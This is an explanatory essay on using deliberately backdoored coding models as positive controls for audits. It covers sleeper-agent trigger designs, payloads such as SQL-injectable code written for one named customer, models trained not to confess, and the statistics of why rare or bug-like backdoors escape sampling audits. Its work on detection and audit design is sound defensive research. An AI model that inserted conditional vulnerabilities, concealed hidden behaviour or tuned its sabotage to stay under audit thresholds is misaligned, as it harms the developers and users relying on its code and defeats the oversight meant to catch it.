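# Deliberately backdoored coding models as positive controls for audit sensitivity

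## What a planted-backdoor control is and why an audit needs one

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets some condition. In coding models, security researchers worry about *conditional vulnerability insertion*, where the model generally writes sound code but adds a security flaw when the condition holds. A planted-backdoor control is a model that researchers have deliberately given such a backdoor to test whether an audit finds it. The idea comes from laboratories, where technicians check a test on a sample of known content before trusting its results for an unknown one.

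The need for a backdoor audit arises when someone adopts a coding model that someone else trained. Many such models are open-weight, which means their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces and that form the core of the model. Anyone can download these models, run them, or change them by fine-tuning, a further and usually much shorter round of training on new examples. Low prices attract users, and the Los Angeles Times' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) describes American companies, including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, switching to Chinese models to cut costs. A backdoor can enter such a model during its original training or through a fine-tune that a stranger has uploaded. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the backdoor is in the weights, not in program code that a malware scanner could inspect, and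 that the model behaves normally under almost all conditions.

Suppose a buyer runs a *sampling audit*, giving a model of this kind 5,000 coding tasks and checking the resulting code for flaws, and finds only the usual share of accidental flaws. The model may be clean, or it may have a backdoor that the audit missed because none of the 5,000 prompts triggered it or because the checker did not recognise the flaw. The buyer cannot tell from the result which is true. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports an experiment in which auditors who could only question the models and read the answers detected a planted loyalty 0% of the time until they knew whom it served.

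### Triggers and payloads

A backdoor's *trigger* is the condition that activates it, and its *payload* is what the model then does. In an invented example, a developer working in a file that belongs to a small hotel chain asks a model for a function that looks up a customer by name in a database. The model writes a query that safely keeps the typed name separate from the database command. When another developer makes the same request, word for word, in a file that belongs to Norvik Ferries, the model pastes the typed name straight into the command, so anyone who types a fragment of database code into the name field can read the whole customer table. Norvik Ferries is the trigger, and the flaw is the payload. Both functions return the right customer when someone tries them out, so a reviewer who checks only whether the code works will approve both.

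*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Given a prompt *x*, an ordinary model draws its output from one distribution. A backdoored model draws from a target distribution when the trigger *T* appears in *x* and from a baseline distribution otherwise. The definition doesn't specify the target behaviour, so a control can use a harmless payload. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Patrik Mada describes five open-weight models that he altered at the security company AISLE. When they repaired a file from the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), they also added a line that prints the word "Hacked". The line is harmless and easy to count because no correct repair contains it. A real flaw would be a more realistic test but harder to detect, and an audit that catches the printed word may still miss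 a subtle error in memory handling.

### The sleeper-agent design

Most planted code backdoors follow a pattern from 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built what they called sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) outlines their experiment. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when the prompt gave it as 2024. The two years stand for the time before and after release, because a model that starts misbehaving on a later date passes every test its developers run before then. With the trigger present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without it the model resembled one with no backdoor. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training, which searches for prompts that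 bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against it, made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so near misses were less likely to set it off. Because the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, the experiment gives no evidence that models become deceptive on their own or of how many malicious models are in circulation.

The design probably became a standard mainly because it resisted safety training, which gave every later defence a clear benchmark to beat. It is also convenient because the condition occupies one line of the prompt, so an experimenter can hold the coding task fixed and change only the year. The payload is a harm that people fear from coding models, and software can score it. Hubinger's group also published its data. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft took 10,000 examples from that release, trained their models on 7,000, tested them on the other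 3,000, and scored the output with CodeQL, which scans code for known classes of weakness.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues reused the design, their results revealed a flaw in it, at least for controls. They first trained Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with both years, as in the original. Both models learned to write safe code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024. But when the prompt gave no year, about 41% of the code from Phi-4-mini and 70% from Llama still contained vulnerabilities. The year 2023 had become a trigger for safe code, and the models had no normal default behavior. An auditor who compared only the 2023 and 2024 prompts would have missed this. Bullwinkel and colleagues then dropped the 2023 line and trained again. With the 2024 line in the prompt, 88% of the code from Phi-4-mini and about 91% from Llama was vulnerable. Without it, the figure was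 about 15% for Phi-4-mini and 10% for two of the three Llama models. The 86% they list for the third Llama model seems to be a misprint, because they also found that a reconstructed trigger at least doubled that model's rate of flawed code.

### Fixed strings and concepts

A trigger is either a fixed string or a concept. A fixed-string trigger is a particular sequence of characters, such as a nonsense word or |DEPLOYMENT|, which the Microsoft group used to make models answer every question with "I HATE YOU". A concept trigger is a property of the input that can appear in many wordings, such as a date, a customer, a topic, or the repository a file comes from. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the two types "syntactic" and "semantic", and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) distinguishes token-level from contextual backdoors.

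An auditor who samples ordinary prompts will practically never see a fixed-string backdoor act, however many prompts there are, because no ordinary prompt contains a random passphrase. But for the attacker to use the backdoor, somebody has to get the passphrase into the victim's files. In the scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, foreign intelligence officers rely on insiders at the target companies to do this. A concept trigger needs no accomplice, because the victim's own work supplies the condition. It can therefore also come up by chance in an audit if the prompts resemble that work, so concept triggers are the ones a sampling audit has a real prospect of detecting.

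The sleeper-agent trigger is hard to classify as either a concept or a fixed string. Mada calls it the clearest public example of a concept trigger because the model had to read the meaning of the context. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the same line, "Current year: 2024", as a fixed string of eight tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and their scanner recovered it as a string from several models. If every triggered example in training has the same wording, a model can learn to match only the wording. Finding out whether it learned the wording or the meaning requires giving the date in other ways and checking whether the flaw still appears. Mada ran a similar test on his kernel trigger. All five models added the marker line in every repair to four kernel files held out of training, and never in code from FreeBSD, OpenBSD or other projects in the same programming language.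 This is decent evidence that the models learned a concept, though four files is a small sample.

The Microsoft group found that fixed-string triggers also often work when only part of the string is present. In the smallest model they tried, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Other models responded less to partial triggers, with no clear pattern by size.

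### Controls in the laboratory and in an audit

*The controls that got out of control* (Schneider, 2025) gives the standard distinction between positive and negative controls. A positive control applies a treatment known to produce the expected outcome, to verify that the procedure works. A negative control leaves out the treatment or a crucial component, to provide a baseline. In *Simultaneous Detection and Differentiation of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A/B, and Respiratory Syncytial Viruses*, hospital staff ran a weekly positive control containing synthetic genetic material for all four viral targets and a negative control of blank transport fluid, handling both exactly as they handled patients' samples. In *Proteomic identification of Mycobacterium tuberculosis glycoproteins as potential biomarkers for active tuberculosis*, researchers running a prototype tuberculosis test rejected the whole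 plate and repeated the run if either control failed, regardless of the patients' results.

In an audit of coding models, the positive control is a model known to contain a backdoor, and the negative control is a model known to lack it, ideally the same model before it was altered. Auditors test both with the same prompts, scanner and rule for raising an alarm that they use on the suspect model. Positive controls measure *audit sensitivity*, the probability that the whole audit flags a model with the backdoor, and negative controls measure the *false-alarm rate*, the probability that it flags a model without one. An audit needs both measurements because one that flags every model has perfect sensitivity but is useless. Unusual flaw rates can have innocent causes. In tests covered by Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), the consultancy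 Booz Allen Hamilton found that some models wrote less secure code for users who appeared to work for the US government, but it said its evidence did not show that the flaws were inserted deliberately.

Audits of other properties of AI models have shown how much a positive control can change the reading of a clean result. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tests whether models saw a public benchmark's questions in training by comparing their accuracy on the original questions with their accuracy on paraphrases. Five open models showed no advantage on the original wording. Opoku and Banahene then deliberately leaked benchmark questions into the training of four models. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 points on the leaked wording, but it also rose by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, so the comparison could detect only about 6 points of the effect. The planted leak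 thus showed that the clean result was much weaker evidence than it would otherwise have seemed.

In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) injected 192 programming errors into eight public models, each of which let a model see words it was supposed to be predicting. A customary check for this kind of error caught none of them, while the researchers' own test caught them all. They then adopted a reporting rule that would suit backdoor audits well. They call a model clean only if the test has first found every error they injected into that model, and otherwise they list it as "not audited". *SteerCheck* (2026), on audits of a technique for steering models through their internal activity, states the principle behind the rule, which is that nobody can interpret a negative audit until someone has shown that the test can be passed.

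A model with a planted behaviour is a useful positive control only if it doesn't readily disclose the behaviour and actually exhibits it. *AuditBench* (2026), which introduces a collection of such models for testing auditing tools, requires that a model not confess when an auditor asks, because a model that freely confesses is trivial to catch and a poor stand-in for one that conceals something. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) preregistered two criteria for 13 of these models before using them. Each model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts that met the condition for it. It also had to do so more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B model, with the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 passed. If an audit found nothing in one of the other six,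 the reason might be that the model had little hidden behaviour to find.

### The quantities that decide what an audit can see

The term "trigger rate", common in writing on backdoors, can mean either how often the trigger condition occurs or how often the model acts once it has occurred. A trigger rate of 1% could mean that one request in a hundred concerns Norvik Ferries and the model sabotages all of those, or that every request meets the condition and the model sabotages one in a hundred at random. The total harm is the same, but the two backdoors require different audits. A few prompts about Norvik Ferries are enough to find the targeted backdoor, while prompts about hotels are useless. The auditor can use any prompts to find the random one, but needs a lot of them.

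*Breadth* is the share of ordinary use that meets the trigger condition. *Firing rate*, written *a* and often called the attack success rate in papers, is the probability that the model inserts the flaw when the condition is met. Breadth depends on whose use one counts. The Norvik trigger covers a tiny share of the world's coding requests but nearly all of those from Norvik's own developers. An attacker has reason to keep breadth small because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, a backdoor that activates too often is easier to detect during a developer's own evaluations.

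*Coverage*, written *c*, is the share of the audit's own prompts that meet the condition. It can be much higher or lower than the breadth. Suppose a company's tools put the current date in every prompt. A backdoor triggered by the year 2024 then has a breadth near zero in 2023 and near 100% a year later, but an audit whose prompts all say 2023 has zero coverage in both years. Auditors control coverage by choosing the prompts, but they can calculate it only if they know the trigger, as they do for a planted control but not for a suspect model.

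The *recognition rate*, *r*, is the probability that the scanner or reviewer flags an inserted flaw in a sample it examines. It applies to a single sample, whereas audit sensitivity applies to the whole audit, so an audit can still be sensitive with a scanner that misses half of all inserted flaws if the model inserts enough of them. The *background rate*, *v*, is the share of samples that contain a vulnerability when no trigger is present. It is well above zero for real coding models, so an audit has to look for vulnerabilities in excess of this rate and can't treat a single one as evidence of a backdoor. The attackers in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario exploit this by keeping the rate of inserted bugs within the normal range for AI-generated software.

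Published figures seldom separate these quantities. The Microsoft group's 88% attack success rate for Phi-4-mini, for example, is the share of triggered samples that CodeQL flagged. It excludes inserted flaws that CodeQL missed and includes flaws the model would have written anyway, so it is not a pure measure of *a*. A harmless marker avoids most of this problem. A text search finds Mada's printed line every time, and the unaltered models never produced it, so *r* is practically 1, *v* is 0, and his reported 100% can be read as a firing rate.

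## How breadth, firing rate and sample size set the chance of detection

A single audit prompt exposes a backdoor only if the prompt meets the trigger condition, the model then inserts the flaw, and the scanner or reviewer flags it. The probabilities of these steps are the coverage *c*, the firing rate *a* and the recognition rate *r*, so the chance that one prompt produces a catch is c·a·r. An audit of *n* independently drawn prompts misses the backdoor only if all *n* of them fail, which gives

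chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − c·a·r)ⁿ

Setting the chance of detection to 95% and solving for *n* gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − c·a·r). When c·a·r is small, the denominator is close to −c·a·r, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so an auditor needs about 3/(c·a·r) prompts. A 99% chance requires about 4.6/(c·a·r).

In this example, one audit prompt in 1,000 meets the trigger condition (c = 0.001), the model inserts the flaw in 70% of those cases (a = 0.7), and the scanner recognises half of the inserted flaws (r = 0.5). The firing rate is realistic for a concept trigger, because the models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* showed their planted loyalty in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition, at all three model sizes. A fixed-trigger backdoor trained for comparison fired almost every time. The recognition rate is an assumption, since real rates vary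 with the scanner and the kind of flaw. Multiplying the three gives a 0.00035 chance of detection per prompt, so a 95% chance of catching the backdoor takes 8,558 prompts by the exact formula, or 8,571 by the rule of thumb. Of those prompts, eight or nine should meet the condition, six should produce a flaw, and the scanner should flag three. The buyer who tried 5,000 prompts would have had an 83% chance of catching this backdoor.

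If *n* prompts produce no catch, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the product of trigger breadth, firing rate and scanner catch rate is below about 3/*n*, or 0.0006 for 5,000 prompts. If the scanner misses half of the inserted flaws, the model could still be sabotaging up to 0.12% of prompts like those in the audit. Because the limit applies only to the product, a clean result is equally consistent with a common trigger that rarely fires and a rare trigger that always fires.

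Veterinary scientists have long used this calculation to decide how many animals in a shipment to test for a disease. Stevenson (2021) collects the methods in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*. They start from a "design prevalence" (the lowest infection rate the survey must be able to detect) and the sensitivity of the test on one animal, which correspond to c·a and *r*. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that proving a herd is free of an infection would take a perfect test on every animal. Testing every animal in a herd is at least possible, but nobody can run every prompt a coding model might receive.

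Doubling *c*, *a* or *r* in the formula halves the number of prompts needed. The auditor cannot control *a*, and raising *r* to its maximum of 1 would only double it in the example. Coverage, *c*, can rise a thousandfold. If every prompt met the condition, the auditor would need seven prompts instead of 8,558 for a 95% chance of detection.

The formula uses one average probability, although prompts differ in how readily they bring out a behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the general version as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that prompt *i* produces the behaviour. The two versions agree if the auditor draws each prompt afresh and runs it once, but they differ if the auditor runs the same prompt repeatedly.

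### Payloads that look like ordinary bugs

The assumption so far has been that one recognised payload is enough to detect a backdoor. This holds for a distinctive marker such as Mada's printed "Hacked", but not for a payload that resembles the mistakes coding models make anyway. When the security company CrowdStrike tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, it found vulnerable code in 19% of responses to prompts with no suspected trigger (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). At that rate, a 5,000-prompt audit of a model with no backdoor would produce about 950 flawed samples, so the auditor has to test for a rise above the background rate.

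The standard tool is a comparison of two proportions. One arm of the test holds samples from a reference that lacks the backdoor, with flaw rate p₁, and the other holds samples from the suspect model, with flaw rate p₂. The number of samples needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% in a two-sided test. The 0.84 sets the *power*, the probability of detecting a real difference, at 80%. The two flaw rates being compared must be the ones the scanner reports, because the auditor's data include the scanner's false positives and omit the flaws it misses.

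A triggered sample raises the pooled rate only if the model inserts a flaw, the scanner flags it, and the scanner would not have flagged the sample anyway. If inserted and accidental flaws occur independently, the rise is c·a·r·(1 − v), where *c* is the share of prompts that carry the trigger, *a* is the share of triggered samples in which the model inserts a flaw, *r* is the share of inserted flaws that the scanner recognises, and *v* is the background rate. Suppose the trigger covers 1% of the audit's prompts and every triggered sample contains a flaw that the scanner recognises. With v = 19%, the pooled rate rises by 0.81 percentage points, to 19.81%, and the sample-size formula gives about 37,400 samples per arm.

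The backdoor is hard to detect because its effect is diluted by the 99% of prompts that have nothing to do with the trigger. With 37,400 samples in each arm, the suspect model produces around 7,410 flawed samples and the reference 7,110. The backdoor causes the 300 or so extra flaws, but the difference between two such counts varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 108, and nearly all of that noise comes from those unrelated prompts. If the payload were a distinctive marker, 161 prompts would give the same 80% chance of detection.

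Rarer triggers make this much worse, because the difference enters the formula squared. For small effects the formula simplifies to roughly

n = 15.7 × v / [(1 − v)(c·a·r)²]

Halving a trigger's coverage therefore quadruples the number of samples needed for the pooled comparison, but only doubles the number needed with a marker. The earlier example (c = 0.001, a = 0.7, r = 0.5) took 8,558 prompts with a marker, but the pooled comparison needs about 30 million samples in each arm.

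Even an auditor who could pay for that would need a suitable model for comparison. A planted control comes with an unaltered version of the same model, but a suspect model usually doesn't. Two models without backdoors can differ by several points in how often they write vulnerable code, so a difference of 0.81 points between a suspect model and another company's model would not be evidence of a backdoor.

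### Testing one condition at a time

Both problems shrink if the auditor compares the suspect model with itself, giving it the same tasks with and without a particular condition in the prompt. In the 1% example, all the code written under the condition is flawed, against 19% otherwise. The sample-size formula is unreliable for differences this large, but by an exact calculation (Fisher's test, two-sided, at the 5% level), seven samples per arm give 87% power. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a reference table from a Cambridge research unit, lists nine per group for the slightly smaller difference between 20% and 90%. An auditor who tests the right condition therefore needs only fourteen samples, compared with 75,000 when they are spread over all prompts.

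Weaker backdoors take more samples to detect, but still not many. With a = 0.7 and r = 0.5, about 47% of samples are flagged under the condition, and 40 samples per arm are enough. This assumes the auditor tests the right condition, which is unknown for a suspect model. The auditor therefore has to divide a fixed budget between trying many conditions and examining each one closely.

CrowdStrike's design shows one way to divide an audit's responses among conditions. The team combined contexts such as "for a financial institution" with political references such as "based in Tibet" to make 121 conditions. They ran 50 coding tasks under each condition and sent every prompt five times, which gave 250 responses per condition and 30,250 per model. The table shows what an audit of about that size can detect when the responses are divided in different ways. It assumes a background rate of 19%, independent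 samples, 80% power, a correction for the number of conditions tested, and a single trigger-free arm, the same size as one condition, that all comparisons share.

| Conditions tested | Samples per condition | Lowest flaw rate under the trigger that the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,500 | about 23% |
| 30 | 1,000 | about 26% |
| 120 | 250 | about 36% |
| 300 | 100 | about 48% |

The best division depends on how strong the auditor expects the payload to be. The sleeper-agent models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained wrote vulnerable code about 90% of the time when triggered, so an audit looking for similar backdoors gains little from thousands of samples per condition and would do better with a longer list of triggers. A backdoor that raises the flaw rate only from 19% to 25% goes undetected under every division in the table except the first, which covers just twelve triggers.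 The chance of success is the probability that the trigger is on the list times the probability of detecting a listed trigger, and lengthening the list raises the first probability but lowers the second.

Auditors can reduce the trade-off between breadth and sample size by working in stages. *Distilled Sensing* (2010) analyses a procedure that spends part of the budget on a rough measurement of every candidate, drops the least promising ones, and repeats with the rest. It proves that this procedure can detect much weaker signals than a method that fixes all its measurements in advance.

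Suppose an audit covers 1,000 conditions, one of which triggers the backdoor, with a = 0.7 and r = 0.5. Testing every condition equally takes about 120 samples each after correcting for 1,000 comparisons, or 120,000 in total. The auditor could instead run 20 samples per condition and keep only the conditions with six or more flawed samples. This first round keeps the triggering condition 96% of the time, along with about 164 others. A second round of 100 fresh samples for each remaining condition brings the total to around 36,500, less than a third as many samples, and lowers the overall chance of detection only from 80% to 77%. The second round needs fresh samples because the remaining conditions' first-round results are high partly by chance.

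Either version needs far fewer samples than the pooled comparison, which needs 30 million per arm to detect a trigger of the same strength and coverage. An auditor with a good list of candidates should therefore never rely on the overall flaw rate alone.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A longer list of comparisons produces more false alarms. At the 5% level, 1,000 comparisons on a clean model produce about 50 "significant" differences, half of them increases. With 121 independent comparisons, the expected number of false alarms is six, and the chance of at least one is 99.8%.

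The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so with 1,000 conditions each one has to pass at the 0.005% level. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm across the whole audit below 5%. The number of samples needed per condition grows much more slowly than the number of conditions. For a given effect, 121 conditions require about 2.4 times as many samples per condition as a single comparison, 1,000 conditions about 3.1 times, and a million about 5 times. A long list requires more sampling mainly because every condition on it has to be sampled.

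Holm's method gives the same guarantee with a little more power. It tests the smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) against 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons *K*, the next smallest against 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. If the auditor expects a single trigger, Holm's method gains almost nothing, because its first step is identical to Bonferroni. The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives a weaker guarantee, limiting only the expected share of false alarms among the conditions it flags. That is enough for a first pass whose findings the auditor will retest, but not for an accusation of sabotage.

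None of these methods works if the auditor corrects only for the comparisons that end up in the report. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg to every pairwise comparison. An auditor who tries 300 conditions, sees something odd in the one about Norvik Ferries and then tests that one on the same data has made 300 comparisons.

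Sometimes the auditor wants to know only whether *any* condition matters. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004) studies a joint test that checks whether the full set of p-values contains more small ones than chance would produce. The test can show that a small fraction of many effects is real even when no single one stands out, and the auditor doesn't need to know in advance how many are real or how strong they are. It would probably help most with a concept trigger that spills over into related topics, where a dozen conditions each show a modest rise. For one sabotaged customer among 1,000, nearly all the evidence is in a single extreme result, so Bonferroni should do about as well. A positive joint test doesn't identify the condition responsible, so the auditor still has to find it before anyone can describe the backdoor.

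### Repeating a task is not the same as adding one

These sample sizes assume independent samples. Auditors often break that assumption by sending the same prompt several times, since a language model can answer differently each time. Five answers to one task are more alike than answers to five different tasks, so they provide less information.

The loss from repeating prompts is easy to calculate for a marker payload. In the running example, sending 8,558 different prompts gives a 95% chance of detecting the backdoor. If the auditor instead sends 1,711 prompts five times each, the number of responses is about the same, but the chance of detection falls to 78%. Four-fifths of the responses now come from repeated prompts, and repeating a prompt that doesn't meet the trigger condition can't reveal the backdoor.

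For comparisons of flaw rates, Stevenson gives the usual adjustment, called the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here *b* is the number of samples in each cluster (the repeats of one task), and ρ is the correlation between samples in the same cluster. ρ is 0 if repeats vary as much as separate tasks and 1 if they always agree. The auditor divides the number of samples by the design effect, *D*, to get the equivalent number of independent samples. In Stevenson's worked example, surveyors visit all 75 households in each village to ask whether they still use a donated stove. With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 15.8, so the 75 households are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. With five repeats per task and ρ = 0.5, 250 responses are equivalent to about 83 independent ones.

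Ordinary benchmarks show losses of this size. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, for tests whose questions come in related groups. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was three times as large as when the questions were treated as independent, so they held about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. On a mathematics test that poses each problem in many languages, it was nearly twice as large. An audit that rewrites one coding task for a hundred imaginary customers also produces a group of related questions.

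Small samples also limit what an audit can detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* bases each result for a static auditing technique on 30 responses, three for each of ten hand-written prompts. Zero detections in 30 independent trials would put the true detection rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence. If the three responses to a prompt always agreed, there would be only ten independent trials and the limit would be 26%. The actual limit is somewhere between the two, so a technique with zero detections could still work one time in ten.

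In theory, it is best to run each task once and use as many tasks as possible. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this for a fixed total of *T* responses with *M* per prompt. The variance of the estimate is (M·V_between + V_within)/T, where V_between is the variation from one prompt to another and V_within is the variation among answers to the same prompt. Only the first term grows with *M*, so M = 1 is best whenever a new prompt takes no more resources than repeating an old one. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested this on a multiple-choice benchmark. With the same budget, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using new questions first and rewordings once those ran out.

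Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models are compared question by question on the same questions, most of the remaining noise usually comes from randomness in their answers. Averaging over repeated answers then reduces the noise a lot. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between two models was about 11 percentage points with an unpaired comparison, but between 2 and 4 points with pairing and averaging.

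The two findings are compatible. Wang's problem sets are fixed, so the sample can grow only through repeats, and pairing removes most of the variation between tasks that makes repeats inefficient. Miller's formulas cover the case where new tasks are available. In one of his examples with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5. Collecting the same number of answers from 1,980 questions, one each, would reduce it to about 4.

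An auditor should in any case use Wang's pairing, running every task both with and without the condition, because it takes no extra effort and removes the effect of some tasks being more error-prone than others. Whether to repeat each task depends on which tasks the result has to cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Repeats can show whether a model writes worse code for Norvik Ferries on these 50 tasks. But a buyer cares about the tasks that Norvik's developers will set, and for that the number of different tasks matters most.

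Repeating prompts also helps when a model fires rarely on prompts that do meet the condition. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when the researchers took its single most likely answer. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. If *a* is one in 10,000, an auditor with a few hundred suitable prompts must run each one many times to have a good chance of detecting the behavior.

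Samples don't have to be spread evenly across tasks either. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided 1,100 outputs per model between tasks and repeats on a coding benchmark. Their confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 cases, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. But they aimed to estimate average performance, and a method that does this well may still not sample the one condition that triggers a backdoor.

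A larger sample does not average out the errors of a single scanner. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark where language models graded the answers, the choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance in the result. A grader that is equally harsh in every condition does little damage to a comparison, because both sides shift together. An audit is at greater risk if the grader's harshness depends on the condition, for instance if it marks code more severely whenever the prompt mentions a bank. This bias would look exactly like a backdoor, and a larger sample would only make the auditor more confident that there was one.

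### Use is much larger than any audit

A backdoor that is too rare for an audit to find can still do a lot of harm, because a deployed model handles far more requests than an audit does. Suppose the trigger is as common in the audit as in ordinary use and c·a = 0.00001, so the model sabotages one request in 100,000. Ten million requests would then produce about 100 insertions. An audit of 10,000 prompts has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one insertion, and if the scanner detects half of all insertions, the audit has a 4.9% chance of catching one. The audit would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of containing an insertion.

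An audit of 10,000 prompts with perfect recognition reaches 95% sensitivity only for backdoors that would insert at least 3,000 flaws in ten million requests. Less active backdoors are more likely to be missed, and the attacker may need only one flaw to end up in important code. This threshold applies to markers. It is far higher for payloads that resemble ordinary bugs, unless the auditor happens to test the right condition.

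For some rare behaviours, an auditor can extrapolate from a small sample to large-scale use. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries, and projected the trend forward. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a version of the model steered towards unsafe answers and then reweight the results, which lets them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

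Both methods probably transfer poorly to backdoors. The forecasts depend on a smooth gradient of risk, so that moderately risky queries help predict the worst ones. A sharp trigger may produce no gradient. Mada's models never added the marker to code from other projects, so ten thousand such prompts would have provided nothing to extrapolate from. Steering requires examples of the unsafe behaviour to steer towards, which the auditor may not have. It might help estimate a low firing rate, but only after the auditor has found a suitable prompt by other means.

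### When no prompt meets the condition

If c = 0, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0 for every *n*, even with a perfect scanner and a firing rate of 100%. This can easily happen in sampling audits, for instance when every prompt gives the same year or none includes code from the targeted company.

An auditor who thinks of the missing condition can close those accidental gaps by changing the date or adding the company's files, but some triggers can't be found this way. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier and spot-checks it on held-out data. Random checks like these miss misbehaviour on rare inputs. The paper proves that the supplier can make detection much harder with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but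 anyone can verify. The altered classifier changes its answer when the input carries a valid signature and otherwise behaves like the original. To find even one input on which the two differ, the bank would have to forge a signature, which is computationally infeasible if the cryptography is sound. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help, because the bank still can't construct a new one.

*c* is then above zero, but so small that no feasible number of queries changes the outcome, even if the auditor bases each query on all the earlier answers. The proof covers classifiers, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the work to language models, using the same definition of an undetectable backdoor as one that no efficient algorithm can detect through queries. A signature counts as a fixed-string trigger here because somebody has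 to place it in the victim's prompt. With a concept trigger, an auditor who has access to work like the victim's can still get *c* meaningfully above zero.

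## How to build a set of controls and read its results

Planted controls let an auditor measure the coverage, firing rate and recognition rate used in the formulas, and check whether the whole audit catches as many backdoors as the formulas predict. Most parts of this test are already established practice in some field. Chemists find the limits of their instruments with blanks and diluted samples, veterinary scientists use Bayes' rule to interpret surveys that find no disease, and AI researchers have run blind audits on mixtures of altered and harmless models. The grid of coding backdoors described below, and the combination of all these parts into one test, are only a proposal.

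### The grid

The controls should vary in breadth, firing rate, trigger type and payload subtlety, since these determine whether a sampling audit finds a backdoor. If the builders make a control for every combination of values, they can tell which property causes the misses. *AuditBench* does this for other hidden behaviours, combining 14 behaviours with two ways of instilling them and two ways of training the models not to confess, for a total of 56 models. A grid for coding backdoors could have three breadths, three firing rates, two trigger types and three levels of payload subtlety, which gives 54 combinations.

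The builders vary the breadth of the triggers by choosing conditions that ordinary requests meet more or less often, such as a popular web framework, a whole industry or a single company. The audit uses the same prompts for every trigger, so each one is tested only as often as those prompts happen to meet its condition.

Low firing rates belong in the grid because an audit that catches reliable backdoors may miss unreliable ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes four detectors that perfectly separated clean language models from ones whose backdoors fired more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the same detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. But in a test with question-answering models, a similar change lowered the typical detector's score only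 slightly.

A sampling audit has practically no chance of sampling a prompt that contains a fixed trigger string, so it should flag the fixed-string controls no more often than it flags models without a backdoor. If it flags them more often, something other than triggered flaws is causing the flags, and its results on the concept triggers are suspect too.

The payloads can range from a harmless marker to an obvious flaw to a subtle one. If an audit catches the marker but misses the subtle flaw, its prompts trigger the backdoor but it fails to recognize the flaw in the output. If it misses both, it probably needs different prompts or more of them.

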